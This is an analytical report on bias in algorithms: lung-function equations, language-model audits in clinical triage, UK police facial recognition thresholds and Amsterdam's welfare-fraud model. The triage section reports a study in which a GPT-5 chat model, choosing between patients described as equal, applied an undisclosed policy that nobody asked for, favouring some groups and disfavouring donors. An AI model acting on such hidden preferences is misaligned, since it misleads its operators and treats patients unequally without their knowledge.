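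A more severe rating may help a patient see a specialist, but it may also lead to the same patient being refused an operation or insurance cover, or losing a job. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* offers some evidence that the reclassification is accurate. Black patients whom the race-neutral equations moved from normal to abnormal had lung function that changed over time much like that of Black patients whom both sets of equations rated abnormal. White patients who moved from abnormal to normal resembled those whom both sets rated normal. The evidence comes from a single centre, but it favours the race-neutral equations. Even if the new rating is more accurate, a patient who loses a job because of it is still harmed.

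### Do language models treat identical patients differently?

These disputes concern formulas with a fixed list of inputs. Language models read free text, which may mention a patient's race, job or housing, so researchers now test them with correspondence audits. Using that method, researchers would have found nothing wrong with the care-management algorithm, because it never received the patient's race.

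The largest recent audit of pain treatment found no bias against minority patients or women. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models short cases and asked them to rate the patient's pain and decide on opioids. They varied the patient's race (four groups) and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name, and collected 58,080 responses. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale.

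The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid recommendations. With only six cases, the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. The second part, which used the clinician's 50 cases, ruled out differences above about 16 points and showed that most were smaller than 10. Most of the commercial models it tested were also small, cheap versions. For a patient, the choice of model mattered far more than race. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

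Young and Matthews also found that one model rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when only names identified the patients. Most of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Patients with the other name, Todd Walsh, received ratings much like those of the other groups. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have mistaken the effect of a single name for racial bias.

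Other audits do find effects of race. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* collected 25,380 recommendations on 705 dental X-rays from three commercial models. Race and sex labels changed some of each model's recommendations. The changes were statistically robust but tiny, with the largest under 6% of the distance between adjacent answer categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Black patients slightly worse prognoses than White patients and Asian patients slightly better ones.

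The effects are much larger when a model has to choose between two people. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 chat model choose 30,618 times which of two patients should get a scarce resource. In one scenario, the resource was a place on a hospital's complex care team, much like the places the care-management algorithm helped to allocate. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. They estimated that it would choose a Black patient over an otherwise identical White one 66% of the time, an Indigenous patient over a White one 81% of the time, and a high-status professional over an hourly worker only 31% of the time. The model also disfavoured major donors and friends of the hospital's leaders.

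The model applied a policy that nobody had asked for and did not disclose it. Some people would defend these preferences as compensation for disadvantage, and hospitals have often favoured donors and the well connected. The forced choice probably magnified weak preferences, because the model had no option to declare a tie. It chose the patient listed first 77% of the time, and position in a list is no better a reason than race. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and triage in which asking for a ranking instead of a rating changed results about as much as the patient's or applicant's identity did.

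Most evidence on income and housing suggests that models recommend more urgent care for poorer patients. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same neurological symptoms and changed the patient's insurance, job and housing. All three sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often, by 13 to 50 percentage points. When a ZIP code was the only clue, just Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so. The models' stated reasons barely changed, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed the effect. Wong calls it protective, which is plausible for someone with no regular doctor, but an unnecessary emergency visit can be very expensive without insurance. The finding also rests on a single set of symptoms.

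*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports the opposite, that models comparing patients subtly gave lower priority to those with low incomes. So the direction of the bias can't be assumed for an untested model or task.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could make models more consistent. They asked ten models to rate the urgency of 352 children's emergency department records from 1 to 5, then added one line to each record about race, insurance, housing or another circumstance. The prompt told the models to ignore such details. The researchers excluded one model because its answers varied too much from run to run. Across all the added details, the other nine changed their ratings in 5% to 41% of cases.

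Those rates overstate bias, because adding almost any line can change an answer. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 19% of cases when the line described the child as Black and in 16% when it described the child as White. The direction of the changes is more informative. The model rated 16% of cases as more urgent when the line described the child as homeless or in unstable housing, and 18% as less urgent when it described the housing as stable.

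The steadiest of the nine models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases. It changed its rating in 5% of cases, compared with 16% before the training. It still responded when an added line was medically important, giving a more urgent rating every time the line said that the child was having a seizure, up from 86% before. But nurses had assigned the urgency ratings in its training cases, and Aljohani and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings differ by race, language and insurance. If nurses underrated some children, the model could have learned to do the same from other details in the record, and adding a line about race would not reveal it. Detecting that would require a record of how sick the patients really were, which the care-management study had.

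## Police facial recognition and the choice of match threshold

Police facial recognition software estimates whether two photographs show the same person, and testers who know who is in each photograph can check every answer. It doesn't share the problem of the care-management algorithm, whose makers chose the wrong thing to predict. The accusation of bias is that police searches produce more false matches for some groups than for others. A false match can lead police to the wrong person.

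### How a face search works

Police start with a probe, a photograph of someone they can't name, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers, typically several hundred. Developers train the software on large collections of labelled photographs so that it gives similar numbers to pictures of the same person and different numbers to pictures of different people. To search a database, it compares the probe's numbers with those of every photograph there and gives each pair a similarity score.

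The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains that two settings determine what officers see. One is the maximum number of candidates the search returns, and the other is the threshold, the score a candidate must exceed to appear. Without a threshold, a search always returns somebody, even if the person in the probe image has never been in the database. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate.

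A single threshold can produce more false matches in some groups than in others, because the software tends to give two different people higher similarity scores in those groups. A likely cause is that the training data included too few images of people in those groups. Software trained on few images of Black women learns less about what distinguishes their faces, so it represents two different women's faces with more similar numbers.

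A small difference in average scores can greatly change the rate of false matches. Suppose strangers' scores form a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, and the threshold is five standard deviations above the average for group A. About one comparison in 3.5 million between strangers in group A will exceed it. If group B's average is half a standard deviation higher, about one in 294,000 will. A search of 100,000 photographs from the same group as the probe would then produce at least one false match about 3% of the time for group A and 29% for group B.

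### From Gender Shades to current tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known early evidence of bias in face software. It tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. After the companies updated their products, a follow-up test found error rates for darker-skinned women between 1.5% and 17%. People still quote the 34.7% figure as the chance that a police search names the wrong person, but the study did not test searches.

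In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, tested how well 189 algorithms from 99 vendors identified people. According to ID Tech Wire's summary, some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, and African American women were the most likely to get a false match in database searches.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry still of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States after a false face match. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new limits on how its police use the technology.

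NIST still tests new algorithms, and the best are now far more accurate, but large relative gaps remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites an example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In March 2025, the best system available wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison, but not for a search that makes millions.

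The newest database-search results come from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which makes the algorithm that British police are due to adopt, says it ranked first in NIST's benchmark for searches of police photographs, including a test with 12 million people in the database. It also says it was in the top tier for fairness in false positives.

### Testing the UK's national police database

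British police have been using an older algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

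With no threshold, the algorithm almost always found people who were in the database, ranking the right photograph first in all but three searches. Results differed between groups mainly when the person was not in the database. The table shows how many of 10,000 such searches per group would return at least one wrong person, based on the laboratory's published rates. The last row shows how often the algorithm would miss someone who is in the database.

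| Per 10,000 searches | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, false matches | 7,160 | 3,850 | 990 | 120 | 0 |
| Black men, false matches | 2,680 | 620 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian women, false matches | 4,800 | 2,090 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian men, false matches | 3,860 | 1,580 | 530 | 40 | 0 |
| White women, false matches | 1,490 | 320 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| White men, false matches | 840 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
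| Everyone, missed | 20 | 50 | 100 | 260 | 810 |

Newspapers reported that the system gave false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That is true at a threshold of 0.80, where there are 990 false matches for Black women and 10 for white women. At 0.70 the ratio is about five to one, but Black women get more than seven times as many false matches as they do at 0.80. Judging the thresholds by the ratio alone would therefore favor 0.70, which wrongly returns far more people in every group.

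The individual figures are uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women. Their false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, and a zero in the table means only that the test found no false matches. But the difference between White people and the other two groups at that threshold is far too large to be chance.

Equalizing false positives does not equalize every error. At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm makes no false matches, but it misses 17% of the Black men in the database and 1% of the Asian men. If the same pattern held in real investigations, victims of crimes committed by Black men would be less likely to see the offender identified.

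Real searches differ from the test in three important ways. The real database is about 100 times larger, so each search is more likely to find a lookalike. Security camera stills are usually worse than the volunteers' photographs. White men also make up a much larger share of the real database than of the test database, which would tend to increase their false matches and narrow the gap.

In this kind of search, a false match harms the person whose photograph is wrongly returned, usually someone from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.70 if the probe images had the same demographic mix as national arrests. Asian and Black people made up less than 18% of those arrests but an estimated 56% of the people wrongly ranked first.

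Defenders of COMPAS could argue that its flags were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but an officer would be wrong to trust this algorithm's results equally for white men and Black women. If half of all searches are for people in the database and the threshold is 0.75, a search that returns anyone would include the right person about 98% of the time for white men but only 72% of the time for Black women.

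### The stricter threshold and its reversal

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

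The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, 3,500 would return a possible match instead of 14,000. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The drop in leads was much larger than the loss in the laboratory tests, where even the strictest threshold missed only about 8% of the people in the database. Many of the lost leads may have been false matches, in which case losing them did little harm and may have saved officers' time. Or poor security camera images may get low scores even when the match is correct, so that the stricter threshold hid many real suspects. The 56% and 14% figures count possible matches, whether or not they were correct, so they can't show which explanation accounts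 for more of the loss. To find out how much the fairer setting harmed public safety, the police would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost leads.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below reached that rate, so the police probably use a setting at which false positive rates differ between the groups.

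The bias was also kept from the data protection regulator, the ICO. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that no one had told the regulator until the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

### Equalizing the errors and keeping the tool

People who accept these findings still disagree about what police should do. Some want police to keep using facial recognition but equalize its error rates across groups, some think the unequal rates are acceptable because officers check the matches, and others want police to stop using the technology.

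The case for equalizing the errors is stronger here than for bail, because a face search can be much more accurate than a prediction of crime. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the planned replacement on the same photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the new algorithm never missed someone or returned a stranger, so no group fared worse than another.

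Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, the replacement algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. At a looser one, it returned false matches in 8.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for people over 41. The test used clear photographs and a small database, so it doesn't establish that any threshold will work perfectly on blurred images and a database of 19 million faces. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) nonetheless calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

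Replacing the algorithm requires money and time, but it does not mean losing leads. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and that the company says its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office expected the replacement to be in operation in 2026. In November 2026 it said forces could start using it the following year, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem. Until then, the obvious way to reduce the inequality is to raise the threshold, which the forces have already rejected.

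### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The Home Office defends the use of the algorithm on the grounds that people make all the decisions. A trained operator compares the photographs, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, which gives this argument some support.

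The record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Being stopped can be unpleasant even without an arrest. Police also use a separate system of live cameras that scan passers-by. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says officers held him for 30 minutes after this system wrongly identified him.

The police inspectorate examined the checks in 2026 at the Home Office's request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred probe images or images with several faces. CaraComp adds that officers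 did not always log their searches, which makes mistakes harder to trace. It also reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That gave officers roughly 216,000 sets of candidates to check.

In the United States, human review of the evidence has failed to prevent wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented cases by March 2026. Most of the people arrested were not white, but one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. In Williams's case, a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out of a set of six photographs. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her photograph from a similar set.

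These identifications added little because they were not independent of the software's mistake. A search of millions of faces returns the people who look most like the suspect, so a witness or officer who then compares the faces will see a resemblance even if the match is wrong. A phone record, an alibi or a fingerprint can expose the error because it doesn't depend on appearance. Under Detroit's settlement with Williams, police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a witness picking that person from a photo lineup that directly followed one.

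Even good checks would leave the inequality in place. If reviewers rejected 95% of false matches in every group, about 50 of the 990 false matches for Black women per 10,000 searches would remain at a threshold of 0.80, compared with fewer than one of the 10 for white women. The checks would still spare most of the people wrongly matched, which matters more to them than the ratio does. In practice, review might widen the gap, since people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of races other than their own.

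The nine documented wrongful arrests show that requiring human review is not enough if the reviewer only looks at the same two faces again. They don't prove that police make more mistakes with face searches than without them, because nine is a small number compared with the searches American police must have run, and eyewitnesses misidentified people long before the software existed.

### Whether a fairer tool is better at surveillance

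In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) explains the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". On this view, removing bias could make matters worse, because police could use a tool that recognized everyone equally well to follow anyone, and its backers could cite the fairness tests to justify wider use.

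Some of the harm comes from correct matches. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. By that account, the other 79 stops led to no arrest for a breach, even though the software had identified the people correctly. Many people would consider those stops justified at an event with large crowds. Any objection to them would concern liberty and privacy, so lower error rates would not resolve it.

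Unequal accuracy can also increase surveillance of one group. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its live cameras after a study found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. The national database has a related problem that no algorithm can fix, because it can be used to identify only people whom police have photographed in custody. In the figures the National Physical Laboratory used, Black people were 4% of the population of England and Wales but nearly 10% of those arrested. A perfect search would therefore be more likely to find a Black offender than a white one. The inspectors found that forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them open to searches.

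Giving up facial recognition would have drawbacks too. In Home Office tests, the 2021 update to the national system returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, and police also use searches to identify missing and dead people. The evidence that facial recognition reduces crime is weaker. During a pilot of fixed live cameras in Croydon, police made 173 arrests, and recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but that comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from other changes.

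The government's November 2026 plan to regulate face recognition would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. It would also limit police use of the technology to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. Testing addresses unequal errors, but only the location limit bears on Guariglia's objection, and it would leave officers to judge where wanted people could be.

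## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from a welfare fraud model before relying on it, unlike the British police, who had used their face search for years before they learned of its bias. The city was cautious because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which came to light in 2019. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families into debt, and the national government resigned in 2021. Officials chose whom to investigate partly with a machine learning model that used income and whether a parent was a Dutch national, though how much of the harm it caused is still unclear.

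A second warning came from Rotterdam, which ranked welfare recipients by a risk score from 2017 until it suspended the score in mid-2021. The score had 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later obtained the model and ran the same people through it twice, once with everyone recorded as a man and once as a woman, then did the same for other traits. Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch scored higher. Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity the journalists found. The city's own evaluation found that the score was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Rotterdam did not release data on who in each group had actually committed fraud, so Lighthouse could not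 show whether error rates also differed between groups.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, because applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million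 a year.

Lighthouse Reports also analysed Smart Check, this time with the city's help. Amsterdam shared its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from releasing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The journalists could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

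The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

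The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had decided which of those cases were "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation, so the model could learn any prejudice in their decisions. The cases were also unrepresentative of ordinary applications, because more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

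### Which errors to equalize

Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much the choice of fairness measure mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group) | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating.

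The city chose to equalize the false positive share because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted that harm to fall equally on every group. It decided against equalizing the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because staff need to check only the people the model flags. The rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had done nothing wrong.

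But innocent people can still be treated unequally when the shares are equal. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level and the base rates had stayed the same, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. A smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so an equal share of mistakes would have been spread over relatively fewer people.

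In 2022 the city tried the first version of the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

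### Reweighting the past cases

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias, so it turned to reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain the standard formula, which comes from Kamiran and Calders:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases in the group with the label

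Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 past cases include 700 Western and 300 non-Western nationals, and that staff labelled 320 of the Western and 180 of the non-Western cases investigation-worthy. Half of all the cases have the label, so if nationality made no difference, 150 of the non-Western cases would have it. Each of the 180 gets a weight of 150/180, or 0.83, and each of the 120 non-Western cases without the label gets 150/120, or 1.25. For Western nationals, the weights are 1.09 with the label and 0.92 without it. In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so inputs that merely correlate with nationality help the model less in predicting the label.

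Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions, and the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and that gap grew.

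Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets and found another drawback. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, and this increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

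By Amsterdam's own reasoning, being missed by a fraud model could harm people, because an error that staff overlook at the start can become a debt later. However, the simulations assumed that every label was correct. If staff had been too quick to label migrants' cases as worth investigating, giving those cases less weight would have corrected some of the mistakes.

### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

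| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted version, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

"Wrongly" here means an employee looked at the application and saw no reason to investigate. Any prejudice in those judgments would affect the measured error rates of both the model and the caseworkers, which might help explain why the pilot's pattern resembled the caseworkers'.

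Smart Check also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was barely more likely than caseworkers to flag applications worth investigating. Reports differ on how direct this comparison was. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work on other applicants.

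### Why bias can return after testing

Whether a model is fair depends on the people it scores as well as on the model. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of innocent applicants who have moved house often and 10% of those who haven't. If half of the innocent people in each of two groups have moved often, the model wrongly flags 20% of the innocent people in each group. If, among new applicants, 70% of the innocent people in one group have moved often but only 40% in the other, the same model wrongly flags 24% of innocent people in the first group and 18% in the second.

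Reweighting has the same weakness, because it corrects for the relationship between nationality and the label in old cases. If that relationship is weaker among new applicants, the correction is too large and creates bias in the opposite direction. This may have happened in Amsterdam, where the training cases differed so much from ordinary applications, but Lighthouse could not establish the cause. Lighthouse thinks the threshold, which the city could easily have raised, was too low for the pilot. That would explain the excess of flags, but not by itself why the bias changed direction.

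Chance may have contributed too. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. With more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be harder to attribute to chance. A pilot of this size was enough to detect a possible problem, but it was a poor basis for estimating the size of that problem, especially for small groups.

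Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that even if reweighting removed bias against migrants as a whole, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Such biases are hard to detect because each further division leaves fewer people to count.

### The objection from proportionality

Some critics opposed the model even if its errors were equal across groups. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them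 was "disproportionate".

This objection is serious because few applicants commit fraud. Of 1,000 applicants, 30 would be committing fraud. A model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would produce 24 correct flags and 97 wrong ones. Equalizing the errors between groups would distribute those 97 mistaken investigations more evenly without preventing any of them.

The city could answer that it was looking for all serious errors, which are more common than fraud, and that somebody had to screen the applications. On that view, the model should be compared with caseworkers, who were also biased. In *Researchworthiness*, its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and would cause fewer unnecessary investigations. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant,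 asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

Comparing the model with caseworkers is fair, but the comparison helped the city only while the model did better, and in the pilot it didn't. Smart Check's pilot results would also have been hard to defend under Dutch law. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that a practice with unequal effects is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim, is effective and necessary, and does no more harm than its benefits justify, so a tool that affects groups unequally and doesn't work counts as discrimination.

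De Zwart doubted that a government should be allowed to use other people's past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using AI for such decisions. In *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* ("Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits scandal", 2023), it argued that people in the Netherlands were still poorly protected from discriminatory risk profiles.

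Better safeguards might not win over the people affected. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of benefit recipients found that offering a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged.

Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years. She felt that they were informing the council rather than asking it. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission, has since made the same complaint about government profiling in general, finding that agencies often present it as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision on whether it is desirable.

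### Stopping the model and keeping the caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The team had wanted perhaps another twelve months to improve the model, but the team's manager admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and the projected savings of €2.4 million a year never came. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

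The city then returned to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Since at least October 2020, the council had been asking how officials prevented bias in handling applications, and the city government wrote to it on the subject that month (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Amsterdam promised a report on human bias after the pilot, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised that caseworkers discriminated, and said the council had always said they did.

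Human selection can be far more unequal than Smart Check's. Weerts cites a study that found staff at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. Stopping a biased model reduces discrimination only if the people who replace it discriminate less, and Amsterdam had no evidence that its caseworkers did.

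### Finding the cause before correcting the numbers

Weerts argues that fairness methods cannot prevent discrimination on their own, because most of them adjust a model until some figure is equal across groups, regardless of why it differed. A gap in error rates may arise because the model has too little useful information about one group, because the groups do differ, or because the labels are wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy, and equalizing the numbers may not help the right people. For example, an employer may suspect that past managers rejected good candidates out of prejudice, but the data doesn't show which candidates those were. Developers can also close a gap by having the model make more mistakes about the group that was better off.

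This criticism applies to Amsterdam's reweighting, which gave less weight to cases of non-Western nationals that were labelled investigation-worthy but could not identify which of them staff had mislabelled. The city would have needed better labels to do that, ideally from a random sample of applications that staff had checked thoroughly. Weerts notes that without such a sample nobody can reliably estimate a fraud model's false positive and false negative rates, because agencies know the truth only about people they have investigated. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases of fraud and subject hundreds of innocent people to the scrutiny that Smart Check was supposed to spare them.

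Weerts also interviewed 14 data specialists at Dutch public and semi-public organizations, and none of them used technical methods such as reweighting to remove bias. Several were reluctant to use them and preferred to find and address the causes of a gap. The group is small, but Amsterdam's experience somewhat supports their caution.

In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts partly agreed with Amnesty's call to stop using fraud models but thought that a government could sometimes use one properly. She doubted that such a model would be worth the expense of developing and running it with all the experts required, and suggested that preventing fraud might be a better use of the effort. One of the specialists she interviewed said that some groups get flagged more often because they submit the wrong documents or don't know that they owe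 a payment, and that an agency that notices this can prevent such mistakes by explaining the rules to them beforehand.

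## Language models as résumé screeners

Staff in Amsterdam could see what had raised an applicant's score, but an employer who asks a language model whether to interview someone gets only an answer. Researchers therefore test these models from the outside with correspondence audits. Some studies have found bias against Black applicants and women, others have found bias in their favour, and others have found none. A lawsuit over Workday's applicant-screening software has already brought the question of bias to court.

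### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applications

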